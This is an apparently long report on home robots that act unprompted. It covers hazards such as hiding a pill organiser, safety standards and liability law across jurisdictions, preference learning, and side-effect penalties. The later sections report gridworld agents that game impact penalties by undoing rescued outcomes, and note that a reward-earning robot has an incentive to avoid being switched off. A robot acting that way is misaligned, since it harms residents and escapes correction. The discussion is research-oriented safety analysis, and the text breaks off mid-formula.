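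People often make mistakes with medicine and food because a clue they rely on is gone. For example, they can tell that rice was left out overnight if it is still on the counter in the morning, but it will look safe to eat if a robot has already put it in the fridge. Similarly, someone may check whether their partner has taken their tablets by looking for a used glass beside the sink, and a robot that washes the glass removes the only evidence. An analyst who checks only whether the robot touched the medicine would miss this.

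Some losses are irreversible. Someone can redo a jigsaw that the robot has boxed up, but not if a piece has gone out with the rubbish. A child's drawing on the back of an envelope is also lost once the rubbish is collected. When a robot discards something, the time until the bin collection may matter more than the object's value, because people can undo the mistake only if they notice it before then.

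A robot can also expose private information. In *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*, Ryan Calo, a law professor who writes about robots, discusses the Familiar, a furry companion robot that moves from room to room. He warns about machines that log information about their owners and about the security of anything connected to the internet. A robot that tidies can expose private information even without a network connection. If it moves a hospital letter from a bedside drawer to the hall table with the rest of the post, visiting family may read it. To put things away, it also has to open drawers and cupboards, which a vacuum cleaner's camera never sees inside.

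### People who rely on things staying put

The least visible harm is lost independence. A blind person may have to search every surface by touch to find a misplaced object, so keeping things in fixed places matters more than it does for someone who can look around the room. Branham and Kane (2015), in *Collaborative Accessibility*, interviewed pairs of close companions in their homes, one blind and one sighted, and found that the two created an accessible home together. Companions can tell each other what they have moved, but a robot that shifts a chair by half a metre without telling anyone changes the arrangement they rely on.

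For people with dementia, seeing an object can be the prompt to use it. Namazi and Johnson (1991), in *Environmental Effects on Incontinence Problems in Alzheimer's Disease Patients*, found that residents of a specialist care unit used the toilet much more often when it was in plain view. A robot that closes the bathroom door each night for tidiness could plausibly cause incontinence in someone who had been continent, and her family would probably blame the disease.

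Neither study involved a robot, and a small study in one care unit is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an ordinary house. No research seems to measure what happens when a robot rearranges the home of a blind person or someone with dementia. The mechanism is credible enough for a hazard analysis, which has to work from what could happen, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate how often it would.

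The older resident in the example household has neither condition, but seeing the organiser on the table reminds her to take her tablets, much as seeing the toilet prompted the patients to use it. If the robot moves the organiser, she can ask where it is, but she would then depend on the robot for a task she used to manage alone. Asking also helps only if she remembers her tablets without that reminder.

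### The standard for personal care robots

The main international standard for such machines is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants that support a person's body, and carriers that transport people. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, first by design, then by safeguards and finally by instructions to the user.

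The first edition has a clause on hazards from "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body, explains that manufacturers must make wrong decisions less likely and limit any injuries they cause. Its example is a carrier robot that checks that its passenger is properly seated before setting off. That robot has a known job that it can get wrong. It is harder to say whether moving the organiser is "incorrect", since the robot carried out its chosen chore as planned. A careful manufacturer could reasonably apply the clause to a choice of chore that leads to a missed dose, but a careless one could apply it only to errors in carrying out the chore.

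The ISO standard's definitions don't clearly cover unprompted assistance. The first edition defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" without human intervention. The draft second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), defines autonomous mode as one in which the robot accomplishes its "assigned mission" without direct human intervention, and gives a robot waiting for a command as an example. A robot that helps without being asked has no assigned mission in the ordinary sense, unless something as broad as "keep the house tidy" counts.

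That draft also changes what counts as harm. The 2014 scope mainly covers hazards to people but includes pets and property "where appropriate". ISO's 2024 scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and mentions neither. The old wording gave slight grounds for covering the jigsaw, and the new wording seems to remove them. The draft adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, which are relevant to exposed letters, at least when they are exposed through the robot's data. It drops person carriers and keeps a clause on autonomous decisions, but removes the word "incorrect" from its heading. To decide how reliable a safety function has to be, the manufacturer considers severity, probability and the possibility of avoiding the harm. The last of these ought to count heavily here, because people can sometimes step back from a moving arm but can't avoid the harm from a missing box they have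 forgotten about.

In mid-June 2026, ISO still listed the 2014 edition as current and the second edition as a final draft registered for formal approval. It is unconfirmed whether the second edition has been published since. The final text may also differ from the draft that national standards bodies voted on in autumn 2024.

### Lee's objection

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision leaves out the hardest part, which is how a robot and a person influence each other. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot changes what a person does, and the person then changes what the robot perceives and does next, so safety depends on both and can't be a fixed property of the robot. Lee says the standards recognise some of the resulting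 hazards, including unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions, but set no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

The organiser is an example of the loop he describes. The robot puts it in the cupboard, and the older resident leaves it there after using it. The robot then observes that the organiser is kept there and that she is content with this. Each step looks acceptable to someone who inspects only the robot, but the robot's prediction came true because of its own action.

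Lee also asks who decides what counts as normal ("Whose gait sets the baseline?"). He argues that older adults, often the intended users, have no systematic place in the working groups. He doesn't think manufacturers could solve the problem by narrowing the conditions of use, since a home robot that is safe only around healthy adults in standard rooms isn't really a home robot.

He is right about the loop but somewhat too harsh about testing. A companion document, described in BSI's *Robotics. Application of ISO 13482. Safety-related test methods*, offers tests for several properties, including the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions. The tests are guidelines that manufacturers apply selectively, and a reliability test would still miss a decision that becomes harmful only after the resident has adapted to it. Another companion gives worked risk assessments for high-risk and low-risk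 mobile servants, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482*. BSI says that consumer representatives helped to develop the 2014 standard, though that isn't the same as involving people who use walking frames. The interview contains no reply from the ISO committee.

The 2014 edition warns that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts, and it tells manufacturers to check whether general machinery figures suit older people and children. It sets no limit on how often a robot may move a person's belongings, which is perhaps unsurprising if the committee could not agree on how hard a robot may bump into someone.

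### Standards for humanoids and household appliances

Many humanoids fall over when the power goes off, which complicates emergency stops. A new standard still being developed, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that must actively keep their balance. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, expects it to be published around May 2028. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard.

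ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft as of June 2026, covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict access. It excludes household use and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. That standard covers homes but was written mostly with other kinds of robot in mind, so neither document fully fits a two-legged home robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots, and recognises that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

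Appliance engineers are writing their own standard, IEC 63682, for indoor household robots. The German draft, VDE Verlag's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), was open to objections until 15 July 2026. It covers reasonably foreseeable hazards "encountered by all persons", which includes visitors as well as owners. BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, which records an earlier proposal for the same work, excluded robot vacuum cleaners because they already have a standard. It is unclear whether that exclusion would apply to a robot vacuum cleaner with an arm that picks up socks. IEC 63682 may matter more than ISO 13482 for robots sold in ordinary shops, but its stated scope does not mention how a robot chooses its chores.

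All of these are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. BSI notes that ignoring ISO 13482 isn't illegal in Britain, though a court could use the standard as a benchmark of good practice after a serious incident.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour that changes as the machine learns. The manufacturer must assess hazards that could arise from the learning it intends the machine to do after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs safety functions must keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year. Where relevant, the machine must communicate to its operators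 what it is going to do and why.

Of these rules, the one about the defined task comes closest to covering the pill organiser. But the manufacturer defines the task, and "tidying the home" would be broad enough to include moving the organiser. The duty to communicate is also weak because it is owed to operators. If the partner set up the robot and has the app on his phone, he may learn that the robot is about to move the organiser, but the woman who needs it may not.

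The Regulation's strictest check is a required assessment by an outside body, which also applies to certain self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A learned system that detects people and stops the arm to prevent collisions could fall into this group, although it is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. The software that chooses the next chore, and that led the robot to hide the tablets, almost certainly doesn't, because choosing chores isn't a safety function in any ordinary sense.

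It's also uncertain how many home robots the Regulation will cover. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment laws, and a towel-folding robot that connects to Wi-Fi seems to fit that description. The committee behind ISO 13482 evidently expects the Regulation to cover some of the robots in its standard, since the 2024 draft has an annex linking the two. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Recognition is further along for factory robots. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* gives 7 September 2026 as the date of the European references for the 2025 industrial robot standards.

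The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products that sector laws do not. It requires companies to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant, and the risks to vulnerable consumers such as older people and children. Unprompted robots choose their chores by prediction, so this general law may fit them better than sector laws do, but it gives no test for when a prediction is good enough to act on.

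The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs outside assessment. The Act requires risk management, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment delayed these duties, until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Under the political agreement behind the amendment, AI in machinery was to fall under the Machinery Regulation instead of directly under the Act, and the Commission could add AI requirements there. Manufacturers may want to check the final wording, but the software that picks chores is probably not high-risk either way, because it isn't a safety component.

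### Who pays afterwards

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of the group it is meant for. A manufacturer stays liable for defects that come from updates under its control. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

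Suppose the older resident misses her blood thinner for two days and has a stroke. Her family would have to prove that the missed tablets caused the stroke, that she missed them because the robot had put the organiser in the cupboard, and that a defect made the robot put it there. The Directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as the log that shows when and why the robot moved the organiser. If the case is still too technically complex for the family to prove, the court can presume a defect or causal link that is at least likely. The family would still have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect a tidying robot to leave medicine alone. That argument seems strong when the robot recognised the box as a pill organiser.

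Compensation under liability law covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data. It does not cover loss of privacy alone. A woman who used to manage her own tablets and now has to ask where they are has no obvious claim. If the robot puts a partner's unfinished jigsaw back in its box undamaged, the partner loses several evenings' work but probably no money. Liability law gives companies the most reason to prevent injuries that can be traced to the robot, and harm from a missed dose often can't be traced that way.

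### The United States, China and South Korea

The United States relies more on action after products are sold. Companies don't need federal approval to sell most consumer products, including home robots, unless the product has a medical purpose. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. Injured people can sue under state law, and in many states they can argue that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A robot that asks before touching medicine seems to be such a design. Voluntary standards partly make up for the lack of required approval. ULSE (2025), the standards organisation associated with UL, says it brought the accessibility researcher J. Bern Jordan onto the committee for a robot standard to advise on older and disabled people. This partly addresses,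 for an American standard, Lee's complaint about ISO.

China has adopted the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 36530, so its standard has the same definition of autonomy and the same ambiguity about "incorrect" decisions. Recommended standards don't bind companies as mandatory ones do. Chinese law makes producers liable for harm from defective products, and defines a defect partly as an unreasonable danger to people or property. On paper, that is closer to EU law than to US law, but a claimant in any of the three would have the same difficulty showing that a robot was defective when it had completed its chore successfully.

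South Korea is trying to pass laws specifically for robots. 이 (2026), in *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'*, counts five bills between June and November 2026, divided among three ministries. Some focus on the safety of the product and others on the safety of the places where robots work. Kim Jun, of the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, told a seminar that certifying a product as safe is separate from whether using it is safe. He also said that recertifying robots after every software update would be a heavy burden, and he wants the law to distinguish minor changes from major ones. That distinction is sensible but will be hard to draw for robots that act unasked, because a one-line change to a confidence threshold looks minor but could make a robot move a user's walking frame ten times as often.

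Britain has had calls for legislation on somewhat different machines. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* reports a 2025 appeal for tailored rules on home care robots such as ElliQ, which talks to older people and gives them reminders. A device that only talks can give bad advice about tablets, but it can't move them.

### Whether anybody asked

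Under these standards and laws, a machine must be safe for its intended use, whether a resident requested the action or the robot chose it. There is a case for keeping this approach, because a legal rule against unrequested actions would forbid a smoke alarm from sounding and a robot from turning off a forgotten hob.

The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to examine how the robot chooses what to do. A manufacturer can partly make up for this by listing, in its description of the intended use, the permitted chores, the protected objects and the residents it has considered, including those who never agreed to have a robot. The list would give the risk assessment something definite to examine, and under the Machinery Regulation it could form part of the defined task that the robot must not exceed. The older resident's family could also cite it if the robot moved the organiser anyway.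 But the law gives companies some reason to keep the description vague, because more of what the robot does then falls within its "task". An assessor should send back a description such as "general household assistance".

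## Learning what residents want left where it is

A manufacturer can list protected objects, but nobody can list everything that residents want left alone. An older resident would probably name her pill organiser but might not think of the armchair she leans on halfway to the bathroom, because nobody has had a reason to move it before. A robot could fill some of these gaps by learning from how residents arrange their home, what they do each day, and what they put back after the robot moves it. Each kind of evidence can mislead the robot, and the mistakes often disadvantage whoever moves around least.

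### The home as found

By the time a robot arrives, people have been arranging the home for years. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat that arrangement as information about what those people want, which the robot can use without asking them. In their example, Alice sends a robot to a door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been taking care not to break it, and the robot should do the same.

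Their algorithm asks which preferences would make the present arrangement likely, given that someone has been acting on them. It describes a room by features, such as the number of broken vases, and Alice's preferences by a set of weights $\theta$, one for each feature. For any choice of weights, it adds up the probabilities of everything Alice could have done that would have left the room in its present state $s_0$:

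$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \to s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each $\tau$ is one possible history of Alice's actions. The algorithm models her as nearly always picking the better action when the difference matters to her, and acting almost at random when it doesn't. If she didn't mind breaking vases, more of her possible histories would end with a broken one, so an intact vase suggests that she does mind. The robot looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximize $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ and combines them with the objective it already has.

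Shah and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. The robot walked around the vase. It also inferred, from a missing battery and a toy train that was still running, that Alice was happy to use up batteries to keep the train going. Two other methods that penalise change in general also avoided the vase, but they used a battery only when the robot's task rewarded a running train. In another room, a robot with no task saw two apples in a basket and started picking more. Shah and colleagues are unsure that this is desirable, because a robot may pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

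The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked over it. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered more routes. Homes contain many such objects. A family may treasure a box of photographs that has sat untouched on top of a wardrobe for years, and a robot with a long arm could be the first to knock it down.

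The gridworld robot also had an exact model of its environment and a hand-written list of features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the list with learned features, then trained neural networks to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. Their system could infer how a simulated cheetah had come to balance on its front leg. It still needed a simulator, and none exists for how a particular family uses its living room.

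### A jigsaw after three weeks

A simpler version of the same reasoning needs only two explanations. Suppose the robot finds the partner's half-finished jigsaw and thinks it equally likely that he left it out on purpose or forgot about it. A puzzle left on purpose survives each week with probability 0.9, since someone may finish it or need the space. A forgotten one survives with probability 0.5, because sooner or later somebody tidies it away. After $n$ weeks, the odds that the jigsaw is there on purpose are

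$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{forgotten})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^n$$

After one week the odds are 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. After three weeks they are about 5.8 to 1, or 85%.

The answer depends heavily on the robot's initial assumption. If its designers assume that nine out of ten things left lying around are clutter, the probability that the jigsaw was left out deliberately rises to only 39% after it has stayed out for three weeks. The robot could then box up the puzzle even if its calculations were correct.

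The 0.5 also holds only if somebody would have cleared away a forgotten puzzle. If the partner has hurt his back and the older resident can't bend down, a forgotten puzzle also survives each week with probability 0.9, and the estimate stays at 50% however long the robot waits. Two weeks when everyone is on holiday add no evidence either. The evidence comes from occasions when a person could have moved the object and chose not to, so the robot should count those occasions rather than weeks. By this measure, the evidence for leaving the pill organiser in place is strong, because the family eats at that table every day and works around it.

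Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, its state is a poor guide to how clean he would like it to be. Mistaking the state of a room for a preference could be dangerous in the older resident's home. Suppose a magazine slides off the armchair and she can't pick it up. If the robot infers that she wants it on the floor because it has been there a long time, it will leave it where her walking frame can catch on it.

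Physical limits can also make people seem not to care. When Shah and colleagues' algorithm greatly overestimated how long Alice had been active, it inferred that she had little interest in apples, because she could have picked many more in that time. By the same logic, a partner whose arthritis limits him to four jigsaw pieces a week would seem indifferent to his puzzle. But this overestimate did not harm the algorithm's inferences about what to leave alone. This suggests that a robot should treat the state in which it finds the home mainly as a reason not to move things, and rarely as a reason to start a chore.

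The state of a home is also most reliable as evidence of what residents want on the day the robot arrives. After that, some of what the robot sees results from its own actions, which complicates both training and testing.

### Tidying by example

A robot can also learn from examples of how a person arranges things. *My House, My Rules* (2021) introduced NeatNet, a neural network that learns a compact description of someone's tidying style from scenes they have arranged, then predicts how they would arrange a new one. Users gave its predictions an average score of 9.65 on two abstract scenes. A baseline that used another person's preferences scored 5.88. One that put each object in its average position scored 2.17, presumably because averaging different people's arrangements can produce one that makes sense to nobody.

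*TidyBot* (2023) used a language model instead. Its designers gave the model a few example placements, such as vinegar and peanut oil on the middle rack and dried figs in a plastic box, and had it summarise them as general rules for objects it had not seen. The reported success rate in real-world tests was 85%, a good result for 2023. But the robot's job was to put things away, so the figure doesn't show whether it could tell which things to leave out.

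In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) point out that most such systems assume every object must go somewhere. Their system, APOLLO, can also decline to place an object. A small model trained on a few of one user's past arrangements makes the decisions it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. On an existing benchmark with no option to decline, APOLLO chose the right place 61% of the time, against 44% for a variant of TidyBot. The comparison is a little unfair to TidyBot because the variant was given only one of the user's five past arrangements, picked at random.

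Accuracy was much lower on their new benchmark, which has whole rooms and some objects that the robot should not place.

| System | Right place, when the object had one | Correctly left unplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30% | 22% |
| Small personal model alone | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 25% | 47% |

The system that placed objects best was also the most likely to fail when it should have declined to place them, so a high tidying score may be a poor guide to restraint. The benchmark also includes users who keep everything on low and middle surfaces, as someone with a walking frame might, and APOLLO made the right decision for them only 29% of the time. A language model generated all the users, so these figures may not carry over to real people. Real examples are hard to get, partly because recording where people keep things over a long period is invasive, as *When to Personalize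 Household Object Search* (2026) notes.

Examples also leave out the reasons behind them. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) reduces these to four: the place is practical, it is convenient out of habit, related things are kept together, or it is the common-sense place for the object. The pill organiser belongs on the kitchen table by habit but in a cupboard by common sense. Collin and Ayub mention that some people keep things in view because they would otherwise forget them, which fits the older resident better. The reason determines which other places would do. If she keeps the organiser on the table because she can reach it there, the near end of the worktop might be fine. If she needs to see it at breakfast, even putting a cereal box in front of it is a problem.

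### Five mornings at a desk

Routines can supply some of the missing context, because they show what a person does before and after moving something. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a robot keeps written notes on one person's routine. The notes divide the routine into phases, such as preparing a meal, eating and working. Each phase has its own rules, such as bringing the milk when the person pours cereal. About once a second, a model that handles both images and text uses recent camera frames and the notes to choose either a task or no action. At the end of the day, the same model reviews the video and revises the notes, so the robot adapts without retraining.

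Lee and colleagues recorded one person having breakfast and then working at the same desk on five days, for about four minutes each day. They labelled each of 1,146 frames with the most suitable of six tasks, such as fetching the cereal or putting away the empty bowl, or with no action. Averaged over the six tasks, the system's F1 score rose from about 0.20 on the first day to 0.59 on the fifth. The delay before it first suggested the right task fell from roughly five seconds to one. A list of rules without phases reached about 0.37. In one example, a system using such a list kept trying to deliver milk during the meal because one of its rules applied whenever the person was holding the bowl.

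The system with phases also became worse at leaving the person alone. On the first day, it did nothing in 90% of the frames where that was right, but by the fifth day this had fallen to 74%. The fifth day had 118 such frames, taken one second apart, so the system chose an action in about 31 of them when it should have waited. Lee and colleagues note that it sometimes responded when the person only briefly handled an object, and that asking would often be better in such cases, but their system can't ask. In the older resident's kitchen, these mistaken actions could matter more than the gain in F1.

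Outdated notes can be worse than none. When the person switched from cereal to a routine with vitamins, water and a can of Coke, the system with notes on the cereal routine did worse on the first day than one without notes, though it recovered after a single end-of-day review. One bad day is acceptable for cereal, but if a doctor moves the older resident's tablets from breakfast to bedtime, the first day of the change may be when she most needs the organiser to be where she expects it.

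The instructions for the end-of-day review also favour action. They tell the model to "Err on the side of MORE rules, not fewer." If the person did something that an existing rule covers, the model must widen the rule so that the robot steps in more often. The reason given in one version is that the person probably did it only because the robot had failed to act. But people often do things themselves because they want to. If the older resident carries her own bowl to the sink to keep up her strength, the robot would learn from each trip to take the bowl before she does.

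Two other instructions are better safeguards. One requires every rule to copy an action the person performed in the video, so a robot following the rules would not box up a jigsaw until it had seen somebody do so. The other tells the model to treat anything the person says in feedback as authoritative. The five-day test can't show how well this works in a home, because it scored predictions on recordings, and the people recorded couldn't react to the system's choices. In separate trials, a real robot arm completed 41 of 60 attempts at the six tasks.

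### What it means to put something back

When a resident reverses something the robot did, the robot gets evidence it could not get by watching alone. Suppose it puts the organiser in the cupboard and the older resident moves it back to the table. She may mean that the robot should never touch it, that it belongs on the table, or that the robot should wait until after breakfast. She may also just be taking her tablets. Because the robot can't tell which, it is safer to interpret a correction broadly and an acceptance narrowly. After one reversal, it would leave all medicine alone, while after one accepted placement it could repeat only that move, with the same object at the same time of day. This would leave some things untidy.

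Silence is much weaker evidence, because people can leave a change in place without liking it. Suppose it is equally likely that a resident objects or is content. Someone who objects puts the thing back with probability $c$, and someone who is content leaves it. If the robot sees no correction, then

$$P(\text{objects} \mid \text{no correction}) = \frac{1-c}{2-c}$$

For the partner, who can easily reach the cupboard, $c$ might be 0.9, and silence lowers the probability that he objects from 50% to 9%. For the older resident, $c$ might be 0.3, and silence lowers the probability that she objects only to 41%. If she hasn't noticed the change or can't reach the shelf, $c$ is zero and her silence leaves the probability at 50%.

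Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. A robot that treats ten silent days as ten independent pieces of evidence would be 97% sure that the older resident is content, even with $c$ at 0.3. But a high shelf that stopped her on Monday will also stop her on Tuesday, and if the same obstacle is there every day, the right figure after ten days is still 41%. Any estimate of which placements residents accept, including GAP's, has this weakness. Nobody seems to have measured how $c$ varies with mobility or memory, so designers would have to guess its value. They could make silence more informative by having the robot put things only where the person who uses them can see and reach them.

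Complaints can mislead too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a general account of how robots can learn from human behaviour, cites experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how its behaviour compared with what they expected. A resident who is used to a robot removing things may stop complaining, and a robot that measures its performance by counting complaints would then record an improvement even if its behaviour had not changed.

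### Whose living room it is

Alice lives alone, and most of these experiments also involve one person at a time. *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) gives two users different preferences for where eight objects go, but the robot tidies for each of them separately. Collin and Ayub defer homes with several people to future work. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a home as shaped by people who pursue different tasks but agree on what to leave alone. That would work for the vase, which presumably nobody wants broken, but not for a jigsaw if residents disagree about whether to leave it out.

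A robot that pools everyone's behaviour gives the most weight to whoever moves the most things. If one resident clears the kitchen table ten times a week and an older resident puts something back on it twice, the pooled record favours a clear table. The older resident has less influence because she walks with a frame and so moves things less often. A household therefore needs a rule for disagreements that doesn't depend on who is most active.

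| Disagreement | The robot's owner decides | Each person decides for their own things | The robot leaves disputed things alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner, who owns the robot, wants the pill organiser off the table | It goes in the cupboard | It stays | It stays |
| The older resident wants the jigsaw out of her path | It stays | Unclear, because the jigsaw is his but the room is shared | It stays in her path |
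| The partner thinks the grandchild's drawing is rubbish | The robot throws it away | It stays, if the robot knows whose it is | It stays, if the robot knows she would object |

Letting the owner decide is simple and easy to check. *COMMET* (2025) comes close to this when somebody else is in the robot's way or gives it an order, because a language model picks the response that "the user" would prefer, based on five earlier cases. That may be fine for deciding whether to wait for a chair, but for the pill organiser it gives whoever bought the robot control of one person's medicine. A majority vote wouldn't be much better. *Housekeep* uses majority agreement among annotators to decide where objects belong, but in this home a majority vote could let two people overrule the older resident about her own tablets.

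Letting each person decide about their own things protects the most important objects, but the robot has to know who owns what. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes earlier methods that infer ownership from who carries what, and others that use ownership to limit what a robot may do with someone's belongings. If the partner brings the older resident her organiser every morning, a robot that infers ownership from carrying could conclude that the organiser is his. Asking about medicine and other important belongings when the household sets up the robot would be safer.

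Leaving disputed things alone is a sensible default for shared rooms, although it favours whoever put something down first. It also depends on the robot detecting the dispute, which a resident may not mention. It can leave a hazard in place, such as a jigsaw in the path of a walking frame or pills within a child's reach. In those cases, the robot should tell an adult and let the residents decide what to move.

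These rules work best together. Each person decides for their own belongings, and the robot leaves anything shared, disputed or of unknown ownership where it is unless the residents agree. A child's things need an exception. The adults looking after her should decide about dangers such as marbles on the stairs, but she should still have a say in what counts as rubbish. The grandchild only visits, so she can't put anything back during the week, and her brick tower in the spare room may have survived only because nobody goes in there. The robot should keep her things until someone can ask her.

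Writing such a rule into the robot's instructions may not be enough. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models that interpret images and text on 8,707 invented household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that served different values. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and chose privacy less often. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, the models chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. The scenes don't test whose wishes should prevail when residents disagree, but the results are a reason to build ownership rules into the planner so that it cannot choose actions that break them.

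## Limiting changes nobody asked for

A robot will come across objects whose importance it can't work out, however long it watches a household. It could still avoid a lot of harm by changing as little as possible beyond what the chore requires. A side effect is a change the robot causes that its objective does not count. If the objective counts only a clear table, for example, moving the pill organiser out of sight is a side effect. An impact penalty discourages side effects by subtracting from the objective in proportion to how much the robot changes what remains possible in the home.

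Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build the penalty from two parts. At each step $t$, the robot receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the home after the robot acts, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that difference matters. Their example is a robot making an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop it from breaking eggs, but a penalty lets it break them if the reward for the omelette is high enough.

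### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the home as it was on the robot's first day. But residents change their home too, and this baseline gives the robot a reason to undo their changes. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the restaurant can't return to its starting state. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt when they measured deviation by relative reachability or attainable utility. If a doctor moves the older resident's tablets to bedtime and she takes the organiser to her bedside, the robot would have a reason to carry it back to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues expect the same problem when a robot infers preferences from the state of the home.

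A second option is to compare the home with how it would be if the robot had never acted. The robot then has no reason to interfere with the residents' own changes, but it may undo a task after finishing it. Suppose the organiser falls into the recycling and the robot earns a reward for retrieving it. Without the robot, the organiser would have gone to the recycling plant, so having it on the table is penalised as a deviation at every later step. The robot can end the penalty by dropping it back in the bag. Agents in a second gridworld behaved similarly. They took a vase off a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back on the belt, and it broke.

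This behaviour, called offsetting, gets more dangerous with time. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that people may have made decisions that depend on an old change. If the robot moved the towels to a lower shelf in March, by November the older resident may count on finding them there.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalised once for retrieving the organiser, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by throwing it away again. To catch delayed harm, the software also simulates what would follow if the robot acted now and then stopped, and if it did nothing at all.

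A side-effect penalty that compares each action with doing nothing can give a robot an incentive to leave a harmful process running. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. The robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then shuts the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot gets no credit for shutting it.

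"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of safety. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. A robot that is steadying the older resident as she stands up has the same problem, because the baseline would be letting go. Lindner and colleagues also object to simulating a robot that acts once and then stops. To wipe under the organiser, the robot has to lift it, and in such a simulation it would then hold the organiser indefinitely.

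In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed returning to the baseline in which the robot never acted, and rewarding the robot for every state in which the task remains complete. The robot would then shut the door but keep the rescued vase safe. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear finished state, that a large enough reward could make the robot ignore harm that follows completion, and that a robot still earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off.

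Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the robot plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. For a household robot, the period could be one chore. The robot would then have a reason to shut a door it had opened during the chore, but not to reverse changes it made months earlier. This looks like the best available option, although it doesn't account for harm that appears after the chore ends, such as a missed dose of medication at breakfast.

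### Measuring the change

The number or weight of the objects a robot moves is a poor measure of deviation. Pushing the sofa back ten centimetres moves far more weight than hiding the tablets, but hiding the tablets could do more harm. Naiff and Goel make the same point with an AI system that measures impact by displaced mass and so treats planetary orbits as more important than human deaths.

Reachability is a better guide. Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$ as

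$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

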